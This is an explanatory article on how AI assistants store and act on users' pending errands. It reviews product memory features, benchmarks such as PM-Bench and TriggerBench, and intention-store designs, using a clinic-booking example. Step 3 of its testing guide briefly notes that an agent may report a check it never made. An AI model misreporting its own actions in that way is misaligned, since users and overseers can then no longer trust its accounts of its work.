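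Claude might not save the request at all. As of August 2026, it does not store health topics by default, and a clinic appointment could easily count as one. The first time Claude leaves something out for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user allow sensitive topics. It doesn't go back and save what came before, so the user has to make the request again. If the user later turns the setting off, perhaps because of another entry, Claude deletes all the sensitive topics it has saved, which could include the clinic errand even if the user still wants it.

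Gemini may have more ways to detect that the user has found another doctor. If the user has connected Gmail and the new doctor's office sends a confirmation, Gemini can find it, but only if something prompts a search.

In any of the three assistants, the user may mention the new doctor in a chat that doesn't update memory, such as a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, so if the user made the request in a project about moving to a new town, mentioning the doctor in an ordinary chat would not update that project's memory.

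### The clinic request as a scheduled task

Suppose the user also creates a scheduled task in ChatGPT: "Every Monday at nine, check the clinic's portal and book a slot if one is free." The schedule now starts a model call without a message from the user, which memory couldn't do. ChatGPT still needs access to the portal. If it can't log in, it can only remind the user to look.

There are now two records of the errand, one in memory and one in the schedule. The data that Dash and colleagues studied lists ChatGPT's "automation" tool separately from "bio", so the program probably handles scheduling apart from memory. *Memory in ChatGPT* doesn't mention scheduled tasks, so it leaves open whether a scheduled run reads memory and whether a change to memory can stop one.

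On Tuesday, the user tells ChatGPT about the new doctor. ChatGPT updates its memory correctly, and its later answers reflect that the user no longer needs the clinic. However, the scheduled prompt still contains the instruction to book. If the following Monday's run doesn't read memory, ChatGPT checks the portal and takes the first free slot. The user gets an unwanted appointment, and another patient may have lost the chance of one. If the run does read memory, the model may detect the conflict, but it has to choose between an explicit instruction and a remark about a GP.

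With Claude, the result could depend on where the task runs. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, shares its memory with ordinary chats when it runs in the cloud but doesn't use memory when it runs on the user's computer. Claude could therefore find a topic about the new doctor only in a cloud run. Even then, it would find nothing if it had treated the new doctor as a health topic and left it out of memory.

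Google listed several places where Gemini's Personal Intelligence did not work in March 2026, including live voice chats and image generation. The list doesn't mention scheduled actions, so it doesn't establish whether a Monday run would take the new doctor into account. Even if the run does use connected apps, their updates may take some days to reach Gemini, so a change the user makes to their calendar on Sunday may not be available by Monday morning.

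The memory can also be the outdated record. If the user deletes the schedule but forgets to delete the memory, months later the assistant may offer to help with the clinic or suggest a new schedule. If a Monday run books a slot without updating the memory, the assistant may assume in the next chat that the user is still looking for one.

As with Letta's schedules, the user can write the stop condition into the prompt, but this helps only if the run has access to memory or past chats. Having the assistant ask before it books is safer. The user then gets one unnecessary message if the schedule is out of date, although a slot they want may be gone by the time they reply.

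## Testing whether an agent acts on a stored intention

Asking an assistant what the user wanted from the clinic tests only retrospective memory, because the question prompts the assistant to retrieve the request.

Yet most memory benchmarks consist of such questions. In *Mem2ActBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues criticise them for testing mainly whether an agent can retrieve isolated facts when asked. Their benchmark tests whether an agent uses its memory to choose a tool and fill in the tool's parameters.

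*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the difference between recalling a fact and acting on it by ending the same conversations in two ways. In one example of the reminder version, a user mentions early on that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi, and many turns later writes "I've arrived." The model should then bring up the cello. In the recall version, the user asks where the cello is. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It gave more than 90% of the reminders when the conversation contained little besides the two relevant turns, but fewer than 40% at 100,000 tokens.

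A model can also fail to act on an intention within a single response. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting instruction along with other work. OpenAI's o4-mini followed 86% of the instructions when it had no other work and 67% when it also had to solve five maths problems. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the response, such as closing with a set phrase, although Mittal had only six examples of each type. It fell much less for rules that apply throughout, such as avoiding commas. When the prompt set the instruction apart and ended with a reminder to follow it, every model complied at least 90% of the time. This remedy depends on someone giving the reminder, which an assistant running an errand would not receive.

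### PM-Bench: a week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a kind of board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory in ageing and illness. PM-Bench takes an agent through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday actions to move the day along. It also sees a menu of errands and can choose up to eight of them, or none.

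The agent sees some information only if it asks for it. Before choosing, it can query 11 hidden channels, including a clock, an email inbox and an appointment portal. One of Liu and Gabriel's sample tasks, "Book the appointment when a slot opens in the portal", is almost the same as the clinic request.

The week has 83 tasks, of which 57 are due when an event occurs and 26 at a given time. Fifteen depend on a hidden channel other than the clock, and seven are due on a later day than the one on which the agent hears about them. Of the eleven updates during the week, six reschedule a task, three override the original instruction and two cancel a task, which leaves 81 tasks to score. The program also adds 74 lures, plausible actions that belong to no task. At breakfast, for example, the menu includes "Take antibiotic at breakfast", which is due, and "Finish the intake form", which is not. Before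 using the week, Liu and Gabriel checked that an ideal player who queries every necessary channel could complete all the uncancelled tasks on time.

The test is easier than real errands in two ways. The program calls the model at every step, so the agent never needs a timer to start it. The menu at each step also lists possible errands, and an item such as "Take antibiotic at breakfast" states both the action and its trigger. PM-Bench therefore mainly tests the last two of the five checks, which are whether an intention governs action and whether the agent revises or drops it when circumstances change. It covers only part of the third check, since the agent has to look for hidden cues but doesn't have to start a model call.

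### How Set-F1 works

The score has to penalise an agent both for missing errands and for doing them at the wrong time. For each step, the scoring program compares the actions that are due with those the agent chose. Over the week, it counts the actions that were due and chosen (true positives, TP), chosen but not due (false positives, FP) and due but not chosen (false negatives, FN).

Precision is the share of chosen actions that were due, and recall is the share of due actions that the agent chose:

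P = TP / (TP + FP)

R = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose an agent takes 8 correct actions and 4 wrong ones, and misses 2 it should have taken. Its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. Its Set-F1 is 16/(16 + 4 + 2) = 16/22, or 73%.

An agent that never acts scores zero, and one that picks many items at every step loses points for false positives. Steps where the agent correctly does nothing don't raise the score. By this formula, an errand done too late usually counts against the agent twice, as a miss when it was due and as a wrong action afterwards.

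Set-F1 weights a missed action and a wrong action equally, but users may not. They may mind a skipped Monday check more or less than an unwanted booking.

### What ledgers and heartbeats changed

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Qwen3. They tried each model alone and with several aids:

- With a to-do ledger, the agent kept a list of pending tasks in its prompt, with a time or cue and a status for each, and rewrote the list at every step.
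- With a heartbeat, the agent received a periodic nudge that could name channels worth checking but didn't reveal their contents. The agent could switch the nudge on itself, or the program sent it every 30 or 60 simulated minutes.
- With three helpers, separate model calls watched for events, hidden states and updates, and a coordinating call made the final choice.

The table gives averages over the eight models. Changed tasks are those that an update had rescheduled or overridden.

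| Setup | Set-F1 | Later-day tasks done on time | Changed tasks done on time | Wrong actions per week | Queries per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 25 | 13 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 17 | 15 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 22 | 16 |
| Hourly heartbeat | 56.6% | 32.1% | 44.4% | 53 | 22 |
| Half-hourly heartbeat | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 61 | 25 |
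| Three helpers | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 34 | 208 |

Liu and Gabriel's results for each model show that the 65.1% is the average of all eight models, although they attribute it to "a GPT-5.4 agent" in their abstract. GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1% with the optional heartbeat. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, cite 65.1% as the best published result.

The ranking of the aids is also fragile, because each model went through the week only once in each setup. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 42.0% without any aid and 71.9% with the optional heartbeat, while the two larger Qwen3 models scored about 50% with the same aid. Without the smallest model, the ledger has the highest average at 65.0%, followed by the optional heartbeat at 64.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large did best without any aid.

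The ledger reduced wrong actions by a third, probably because the agent had to write down when each task was due, but it also lowered the score on tasks for a later day. Two of the ledger's instructions may explain the lower score. The first limited the list to the five most urgent or likely items. The week has about twelve tasks a day, so an errand for the next day was easy to leave out. The second required the agent to identify each task by its number in the current menu. The program reshuffles these numbers every day, so an entry carried over to the next day could point to the wrong errand unless its short note made the task clear.

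With the half-hourly heartbeat, agents completed 15.8% of the tasks that depended on a hidden channel other than the clock, compared with 10.0% with the optional heartbeat, but they also took nearly three times as many wrong actions. Prompting agents to look for due work evidently makes them more likely to conclude that some is due. The half-hourly heartbeat also did best on changed tasks, but no setup exceeded 50% on those or on tasks for a later day.

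Agents did particularly badly on the tasks closest to the clinic request. Single agents completed 8.3% of the tasks that depended on the appointment portal, and agents with the half-hourly heartbeat completed 16.7%. These percentages come from few tasks, but some of the failures have a fairly clear cause. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed an errand because it never queried the library channel that showed the errand was due.

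Making more queries doesn't solve the problem by itself, as the agents had more of the evidence they needed and still chose badly. The three helpers made 208 queries a week, and their system still did worse than a single agent that made 13. In one variation, Liu and Gabriel replaced the coordinator's decision with a majority vote among the helpers. The share of portal tasks completed rose to 25%, but wrong actions rose to 82 a week and the average Set-F1 fell to 37.2%.

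### TriggerBench: reminders that nobody asked for

The tasks in PM-Bench are explicit, but most of the 1,265 tasks in TriggerBench begin with a passing remark, and the user doesn't ask for a reminder. TriggerBench's tasks cover objects left behind, appointments, personal rules (such as a spending limit on takeaway meals), interrupted work, and safety checks that a programmer has switched off for testing.

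Zhang and colleagues wrote up to three versions of each situation. In the plain version, the user's last message makes the earlier remark relevant. In the distracting version, that message also contains an unrelated request, such as asking for a restaurant recommendation. In the negative version, the model should stay silent because the problem has gone away (for instance, the taxi driver has already reminded the user about the cello) or because the user's rule doesn't apply. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the responses.

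The distracting version closely resembles the Monday when the user asks for a soup recipe. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 73% in the plain version to 37% in the distracting one. Both versions contained the same words that should have triggered the reminder, so the added request caused the drop.

TriggerBench mostly tests whether a model recognises that a fact calls for action, which is different from keeping an intention. In one experiment that compares the two directly, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the early remarks so that the user also asked for a reminder, in general words that didn't reveal the trigger. When the tasks involved objects left behind and similar changes of state, GPT-4.1's accuracy in the plain version rose from 57% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it rose from 31% to 81%. The underlying facts were the same, so the gain came from stating what the user wanted done.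 This is good evidence for storing the clinic request as an aim and not just as a fact about the user. However, correct silence in the negative version fell from 82% to 73%.

More reasoning also made the models more likely to give reminders. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 gave 95% of the reminders that were due but stayed silent in only 44% of the negative cases. GPT-4o gave only 43% of the reminders that were due but stayed silent in 83% of the negative cases.

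### What general-purpose memories added

Zhang and colleagues also tested four memory systems with GPT-4.1:

- Plain retrieval found the six past turns most similar to the user's latest message.
- Mem0 extracted condensed facts from the conversation and searched those.
- A-MEM kept notes with keywords and links, and revised them as new ones arrived.
- A simplified version of Letta combined a core memory in every prompt with a searchable archive.

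| Memory | Reminder due | No reminder due | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 55.0% | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| Retrieval | 48.4% | 62.6% | 51.6% |
| Mem0 | 52.5% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| A-MEM | 37.0% | 56.4% | 41.4% |
| Simplified Letta | 64.6% | 54.7% | 62.3% |

Even with "None added", the model had the information, because the whole conversation, about 2,500 tokens on average, was in the prompt. A memory system could therefore help only by drawing attention to the right detail, and could do harm by leaving that detail out.

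Retrieval, Mem0 and A-MEM depend on similarity, which often fails here because the trigger doesn't resemble the remark, as with the soup recipe and the clinic. In three of the five kinds of task, more than 94% of remark and trigger pairs shared no content words. The simplified Letta did better at giving reminders because its core memory was always in the prompt. It raised accuracy from 37% to 54% in the distracting version, but by less than two points in the plain version.

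But while Letta raised GPT-4.1's score on due reminders from 55.0% to 64.6%, it lowered the score on negative cases from 76.8% to 54.7%. Letta still scores higher overall, largely because 976 of the 1,265 tasks call for a reminder. A model that always gave the right reminder, even when it was no longer needed, would score 77%. If the two kinds of case counted equally, GPT-4.1 would score 66% without an added memory and 60% with the simplified Letta. For the clinic request, core memory would make the assistant more likely to act on a busy Monday, but also more likely to carry on with the request after the user has found another doctor.

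The result may not apply to Letta itself. Letta's agent manages its own memory through a loop of tool calls, but Zhang and colleagues replaced that loop with a single model call per turn to update the store.

### Two papers that disagree

Two papers have since tested general-purpose memories on PM-Bench, with opposite results. Zhao and Wu found that all six memories they tried with DeepSeek-Chat did worse than no store at all. The memories scored between 46.5% and 58.3%, against 67.7% without one. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, found that every memory they tried with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than none, with scores from 55.6% to 72.7% against 52.2%. The same was true for their four other models. Three kinds of memory appear in both papers:

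| Memory | DeepSeek-Chat, Zhao and Wu | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 52.2% |
| Retrieval | 46.5% | 66.2% |
| A-MEM | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| MemoryOS | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Differences between the models could explain part of the conflict. In Zhao and Wu's tests, all six memories raised the score of Qwen3-8B, which scored 39.8% without a memory, and lowered the score of Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 57.4% without one. Bei and colleagues' five models scored between 42% and 52% without a memory. Across both papers, these memories help models that score low without them and hurt models that score high. The exception is one very small model, which scored close to zero almost regardless of the memory.

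It is unclear why Claude Sonnet 4.5 started so low, given that the much older Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.4% on its own in Liu and Gabriel's tests. Bei and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, which may have lowered their models' scores.

Another possible explanation is how much of the week each agent could see. Zhao and Wu's agent without a store could read the earlier dialogue. Bei and colleagues write that their agents received the current event and menu at each step, but they don't specify whether the agent without a memory also saw earlier steps. If it didn't, a memory would have supplied instructions it otherwise lacked. The errors fit this explanation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, retrieval reduced the share of missed tasks from 57% to 38%, and false alarms only from 18 to 17 in the week. With DeepSeek-Chat, retrieval raised false alarms from 5 to 46. When an agent already has the instructions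 in its prompt, retrieved notes mostly repeat them, and some are out of date.

Zhao and Wu used adapters that imitate the retrieval designs of MemoryOS and LightMem instead of running the full systems, so those two scores are weak evidence of how the originals would perform. Plain retrieval didn't need to be imitated, and it showed the largest conflict.

The visible context seems the most likely cause, but confirming this would require testing the same model with the full dialogue in view, once with a retrieval store and once without. *TriggerBench* comes close to this comparison with GPT-4.1, which did better with the full conversation than with three of the four memories. *ProMemAgent* (October 2026) also supports this explanation, with a test of delayed intentions in noisy sensory data. GPT-5.4 scored 55.2% Set-F1 with the full context, compared with 24.1% for similarity search and 27.7%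 for T-Mem, a memory designed to predict when its entries will be useful. An agent built for such intentions scored 65.5%.

Bei and colleagues also test a reflection memory, in which the agent writes down lessons from its earlier decisions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it scored 55.6%, the smallest gain of any memory, and its average across all five models was the lowest of the memories. These reflections differ from those in Smallville, but the result supports the suspicion that general lessons do little to help with a particular task.

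One of their examples shows how a memory can do harm. The agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. Related events earlier in the day led A-MEM to retrieve the request, and the agent proposed the call too soon. The user then cancelled the call, but the old entry stayed in the store, and the agent later proposed the call again. A-MEM found the right entry each time but could not mark it as not yet due or no longer wanted. Purpose-built intention stores such as Zhao and Wu's try to fill this gap.

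### What the scores leave open

All the PM-Bench results come from one synthetic week with fixed tasks. Designers can now tune their systems to that week, and a few runs of it don't measure how scores would vary with different errands. The everyday actions between errands are also undemanding, because the scoring program checks only that the agent picks one. TriggerBench suggests that harder work between errands would lower the scores. When a reasoning model had to solve a competition maths problem between the remark and the trigger, it gave about 76% of the reminders after the shortest solutions and 40% after the longest.

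In both benchmarks, the user supplies the task or the fact behind it, so high scores would show that an agent can carry out someone else's intentions, but not that it forms its own.

The tested models are also behind the best models of late 2026. Bei and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to help run their experiments, but they tested agents running on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may well do better, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were already well above the average on PM-Bench, but it is less clear that they would stay silent when they should.

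### Testing one's own agent

Anyone with an assistant and a few weeks can run a small test of this kind. It should use a dummy portal or a harmless substitute, such as a web page the tester controls, so that the assistant doesn't book a real appointment by mistake.

1. Give the agent several errands in the course of ordinary conversation. Include one for a set time, one for an event that the agent will be told about, and one for a change that it has to look for, such as a free slot on the page. At least one should be for a later week.

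2. Put other work in between. Continue until the program has summarised the conversation at least once, then close the session and open a new one.

3. Let the moment come without mentioning the errand. On one Monday, write nothing at all, which tests whether anything starts a call. On another, ask for something unrelated, which tests whether the errand survives a distraction. Judge by the page's access log or the agent's record of tool calls, because the agent may report a check that it never made.

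4. Change some of the errands. Reschedule one, cancel another outright, and end a third only by implication, for example by mentioning a new doctor in a different chat.

5. Add situations that resemble a trigger but aren't one, such as a free slot at a different clinic. Without these, an agent that acts at every opportunity will look reliable.

6. Count correct actions, wrong actions and misses, and report them separately as well as in a Set-F1 score. Suppose the clinic check is due on three Mondays, and the user mentions a new doctor before the fourth. An agent that checks on the first, third and fourth Mondays has two correct actions, one miss and one wrong action, so it scores 4/6, or 67%. One errand is far too few for a reliable score, so use several and repeat the test.

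7. Repeat the test without the memory store but with the whole conversation in the prompt, if it fits. If the agent does equally well, the store adds nothing over that length of time. For the silent Monday, both versions need the same schedule, or the comparison will measure the clock.

8. Ask the recall questions last, since asking earlier would remind the agent. If it can't describe an errand that it missed, look for the fault in what the program saved or retrieved. If it describes the errand correctly, check whether a call took place when the errand was due and whether the entry was in the prompt. If both are true, the model had the intention in front of it and didn't act.

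## Building a separate store for intentions

A-MEM proposed the cancelled call to the insurance desk again because its notes have no field that marks a request as closed. The Prospective Intention Store (PIS) of Zhao and Wu has one. It keeps each errand as a record with three parts:

I = (φ, α, σ)

The trigger φ is the condition for acting, α is the action, and σ is the status, which can be pending, done or cancelled. At step t the agent has some evidence V, made up of the latest text, the time and any replies from tools. The actions due at that step are

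Dₜ = {α : I is in the store, σ = pending, and Vₜ satisfies φ}

Most of the memory systems tested on PM-Bench rank entries by how closely they resemble the current input, but this definition doesn't depend on resemblance. For example, booking at the clinic can be due during an unrelated conversation about soup.

### What PIS does at each step

Each time the program calls the agent, PIS goes through four operations.

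- **Form.** The model looks for new commitments in the latest text and fills in a trigger and an action for each. Code turns them into records with the status "pending".
- **Revise.** The model checks whether the new text changes any pending record. It can reschedule (a new trigger), override (a new action) or cancel. Code applies the change.
- **Filter.** Code alone selects the pending records that could be due, by matching days, clock times and labels for events and hidden channels. If the agent hasn't yet queried the channel that a record depends on, the record stays in the selection so that the agent knows to look.
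- **Decide.** The model chooses which channels to query, reads the replies and picks the actions that are due. Code then marks their records as done.

Code therefore handles dates and statuses, and the model handles whatever depends on the meaning of a sentence. The Form operation is the only one that turns free text into new records. If the model omits a condition at this step, the record lacks it until the user happens to mention it again.

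### Four Mondays with the clinic request

PIS doesn't start a call by itself, because PM-Bench calls the agent at every step. Suppose, then, that a scheduler runs the agent every hour. The record might develop like this:

| Date | What happens | Trigger | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 7 October | The user makes the request | Free slot on the clinic's portal, Mondays at 9:00 | Book it | Pending |
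| Mon 12 October | The agent queries the portal and finds no slot | Same | Same | Pending |
| Thu 15 October | The user says the clinic releases slots at two | Free slot on the clinic's portal, Mondays at 14:00 | Book it | Pending |
| Mon 19 October | The agent finds no slot | Same | Same | Pending |
| Fri 23 October | The user wants to approve any slot first | Same | Offer it to the user | Pending |
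| Mon 26 October | A slot is free that Thursday, and the agent offers it | Same | Same | Done |
| Mon 2 November | Filter skips the record, and the agent doesn't check | Same | Same | Done |

For three weeks this works well. Looking at the portal is a query and only booking is an action, so the record stays pending when the portal is empty. But this depends largely on how the model fills in the fields on the first day. If it had written "Mondays at 9:00" as the trigger and "check the portal" as the action, the code would probably have closed the record on 12 October, because PIS has no field for recurring errands. PM-Bench wouldn't expose this problem because it counts a daily medicine as a new task each day, so every record in it can close after one action.

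On 26 October, the user replies, "I'm working on Thursday." The record is already marked done, and Revise changes only pending records. The agent will therefore keep looking only if Form classifies the message as a new request, and the reply doesn't obviously look like one.

The stop condition has no field either. If the user mentions a new GP, the implementation first shortlists the records that the remark might affect, and the model then has to infer that the remark ends an errand about a portal. Adding "unless the user has found another doctor" to the trigger would help, because the record and the remark would then share some words.

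### Storing the aim and leaving the action open

PRO-MEMORY, a system by Bei and colleagues, stores the outcomes an agent should achieve rather than the actions it should take. Each record has an objective, an optional condition for acting, a label marking it as one-off or recurring, and links to the messages or events that support it. In the clinic example, the objective might be "the user has an appointment", the condition might be "a slot is free; look on Mondays", and the link would lead to the user's message of 7 October.

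The model chooses an action only when it is time to act. If the clinic replaces its portal with a phone line, the model can pursue the same objective by calling, whereas with PIS someone would have to override the action first.

The two systems also treat changes differently. PRO-MEMORY links the later message to the record and never rewrites the objective or the condition. The model reads both the record and the message when it assesses the errand. Suppose the user writes, "Next week, look on Tuesday instead." PIS has one trigger to overwrite, so a single exception could permanently replace the Monday rule. PRO-MEMORY keeps both messages, but the model has to work out which instruction applies each time.

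At each step the program selects up to eight pending intentions, reads the evidence linked to each, and has the model make one of five judgments:

| Judgment | When it fits the clinic request | What happens to the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A slot is free | The model proposes an action |
| Observe | It is Monday and the agent hasn't seen the portal | The agent queries the portal; the intention stays pending |
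| Wait | The user mentions the clinic on a Wednesday | It stays pending |
| Satisfied | The user has phoned and got an appointment | A one-off intention closes; a recurring one stays |
| Invalidated | The user has another doctor | It closes, whether one-off or recurring |

The program keeps evidence for the intention separate from evidence that it is time to act. The current message can't serve as both, so a first mention of the clinic can't both create an intention and trigger it. A judgment that it is time to act doesn't guarantee an action. The acting model also proposes actions, which take precedence when the number of actions is limited, and a final review can drop a proposal that the evidence doesn't support. If the agent doesn't carry out the proposed action, the intention stays pending.

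Bei and colleagues stress that issuing an action is not the same as verifying that the user's objective has been met. The agent may send a booking that the portal rejects, or offer a Thursday slot to somebody who works on Thursdays. Yet the researchers' own rule closes a one-off intention as soon as the agent issues the action, so PRO-MEMORY would drop the clinic request on 26 October, just as PIS does. Labelling the request as recurring would keep it open even after a successful booking, and the agent might look for a second appointment the following Monday. In Cohen and Levesque's account, the goal should last until the agent believes that the appointment exists. A status such as "waiting for confirmation" would come closer to that. Designers who tune their systems on PM-Bench have little reason to add such a status, because the benchmark counts an errand as done once the agent picks the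 right action.

### What PIS scored

Zhao and Wu tested PIS on four models, and it raised the Set-F1 score of each:

| Model | No store | PIS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 66.2% |

With a store, the DeepSeek-Chat agent missed two of the nine tasks that an update had changed, compared with five without one. It missed none of the seven tasks for a later day, compared with four without the store. However, it took seven wrong actions over the week, up from five without it. PIS also took 16 minutes to complete the week instead of just over one, and used at least two and a half times as many tokens.

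Zhao and Wu claim a new state of the art because PIS scored 82.9%, about 18 points above the 65.1% average of the eight models that Liu and Gabriel tested. The best single results in those tests were 79.1% for GPT-5.4 with the optional heartbeat and 78.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex without any aid. PIS leads those results by about 4 points, based on a single week of errands.

The results don't support the further claim that small models with PIS overtake large ones. Gemma-E2B and Qwen3.5-4B beat the average but score 9 to 13 points below GPT-5.4. Qwen3-8B, the only model in both papers, scores 57.2% with PIS, well below its 71.9% with the optional heartbeat, although that heartbeat score may be a fluke.

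The comparison of each model with and without PIS is better evidence, and it shows large gains, but their cause is less clear. PIS makes extra model calls and queries more channels, either of which might help without any records. The schema also suits the test unusually well, because PIS's three kinds of revision are exactly the three kinds of update in PM-Bench. Zhao and Wu leave measuring each operation's contribution to future work.

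### Reminders without intention records

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRO-MEMORY's closest rival, which Bei and colleagues call RWM. In this system, a second model runs beside the acting model and monitors its work. It stores facts about the task, notes on what the agent has tried, and a private summary of progress and open issues, but no records with triggers. At fixed intervals, it updates this memory and then either inserts a short reminder into the acting model's next call or adds nothing.

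Wu and colleagues built RWM for long single tasks, in which an agent may read a requirement early and violate it later while fixing something else. They call this "behavioral state decay", meaning that the information may still be in the context window but no longer guides the agent's actions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 37.6% to 45.9%. The reminders came from the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, which may account for part of the gain. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting model, it gained only 2.4 points. Selective reminders worked better than reminding the acting model at every opportunity or showing it all the notes.

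On PM-Bench, Bei and colleagues used the same model for acting and for memory:

| Model | No memory | RWM | PRO-MEMORY | Feedback given to PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 68.5% | 76.2% | No |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 72.2% | 70.7% | No |

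The last column matters because the other systems received no feedback on their performance. With the two Claude models, PRO-MEMORY received feedback from the evaluator on its mistakes after each simulated day and used it to choose which checks to make on later days. A real assistant would get such feedback only if the user complained. In repeated runs with three models, PRO-MEMORY led the strongest alternative by an average of 3.9 points with feedback and 1.9 without, so about half of its lead came from the feedback.

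RWM comes close to PRO-MEMORY's scores, and with GLM-4.7 it exceeds them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a separate model call decide whether anything in memory matters now. Explicit intentions add a few points, but a gain that small on one synthetic week is modest support for a new kind of store.

These scores don't show whether PRO-MEMORY or PIS works better. Bei and colleagues discuss PIS but don't test it, and DeepSeek-Chat without a store scored 15 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a memory.

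### Whether the store has to last

Bei and colleagues also tested PRO-MEMORY with parts removed. In one version, the program threw away every pending intention whenever a new event arrived. Set-F1 fell by only 2.2 points with Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9 with Haiku 4.5, or about two errands in the week, even though the system's whole purpose is to keep intentions for later. Sonnet 4.5 would still have scored about 74%, far above its 52% with no memory.

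The most likely explanation is that the user's original words were still available. PRO-MEMORY's size limits apply to the memory but not to the acting model's context window, so that model may have read the old instructions there and proposed the right actions itself. The program also discarded intentions but kept the stored observations, so it could have formed an intention again from an old message when the cue arrived.

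Another version of the program supports this. It kept the intentions but read the most recent observations instead of the ones linked to each intention. With Haiku 4.5, the score fell by 8.45 points and the rate of false alarms more than doubled. For that model, finding the right old message mattered over four times as much as keeping a list of intentions from one event to the next. In a third version, one-off intentions stayed open after the agent had acted on them, and false alarms rose with both Claude models.

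Agents may still need a lasting store, because a week in PM-Bench is short. Zhao and Wu's agent without a store used about 820,000 tokens over at least 80 calls, so its prompts averaged roughly 10,000 tokens at most, far fewer than any current model can read. A request that has to last from October to March will pass through many sessions and summaries, after which the acting model and the memory may both have lost the original words.

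The Gemma-E2B result comes closest to showing what happens when a model can't use earlier text. According to Zhao and Wu, this small model can't reliably use long prompts, so much of the week was effectively out of its reach even when the text was in the prompt. PIS raised its score from 4.2% to 66.2%. Neither paper reports a more direct test, which would clear the context window every night and compare the same model with and without a store.

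### The case for typed records

Storing intentions as fields rather than prose lets a program reliably list every open errand, set a timer from a trigger, block a cancelled action and report a record that has been pending for six months. With prose, these tasks depend on a model identifying the relevant sentence. A user can also correct one field without rewriting a paragraph.

In *Neither Layer Alone*, a position paper without experiments, Shen (2026) argues that people can best steer an agent through records of its intentions, because they can see what it plans to do before it acts. Shen wants each record to include its status, the conditions under which it remains valid, its source, a review or expiry date and its revision history.

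The paper's example is the instruction "email the vendor after confirming approval." In one history the approval is current, and in another somebody has since withdrawn it. A model given only the instruction will do the same thing in both cases and be wrong in one. This shows that the model needs to be told about the withdrawal, but a dated note could do that as well as a field could. But a program can check whether a field is empty, which is harder to do with a note.

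A task needs more than a status field to count as a commitment. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review that compares current agents with older designs, points out that the program must also record why the task is still active and which events permit the agent to continue, suspend or abandon it. PIS has nowhere to record the reason. PRO-MEMORY links to the original message, which may contain the reason if the user gave one.

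Ferreira proposes a fuller record, with a target, a priority, a condition for staying in force, a condition for ending and the permitted ways of acting. The agent separately recalculates the intention's activation, which is how strongly it should prompt action now, from the situation. An intention can therefore have an activation of zero and still be in force, as the clinic request does on six days out of seven. "Stop if I find another doctor" would go in its own field, as the condition for ending.

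### The case for plain text

The alternative is a short list in ordinary language that the program puts in every prompt, as Letta does with core memory. This suits aims that don't fit any schema. "Help me keep in touch with my brother" has no trigger and is never finished. To store it in PIS, the model would have to invent a trigger, such as the first of each month. As a line in every prompt, it can influence a conversation about travel or birthdays, and when the user mentions the brother's engagement, the model can suggest calling him. PRO-MEMORY allows an objective without a condition, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an opportunity.

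Storing the user's own sentence as plain text also keeps the hesitations and exceptions that are lost when a model converts a request into fields, such as "ideally not a Thursday, but I could manage if it's urgent". New kinds of request don't require redesigning the store.

Stronger models may need less structure. Liu and Gabriel's to-do ledger, a compromise between the two approaches, raised the scores of six of the eight models. The four that gained most, by 6 to 11 points, had scored below 65% without it. Of the three that had scored above 70%, GPT-5.4 gained one point, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 4 and Mistral Large lost 9. The ledger's limit of five items may have caused some of those losses, so a better ledger might not have lowered scores.

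A plain-text list works only while it is short and the model edits it accurately. Fifty open errands in every prompt would distract the model from the conversation, and the model can delete an errand while tidying the list without anyone noticing.

### A stack of purposes

A third design nests purposes inside one another. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Hippocam, that keeps its current work in a stack. Each entry has a purpose, the conditions for leaving it, and the number of the message where it began. Before every call to the main model, a helper model reviews the stack. It can leave the stack unchanged, add a more specific purpose on top, or close purposes at the top whose exit conditions hold. If it closes any, it can also open new ones in their place. When a purpose closes, another model replaces its messages with a short summary of the result.

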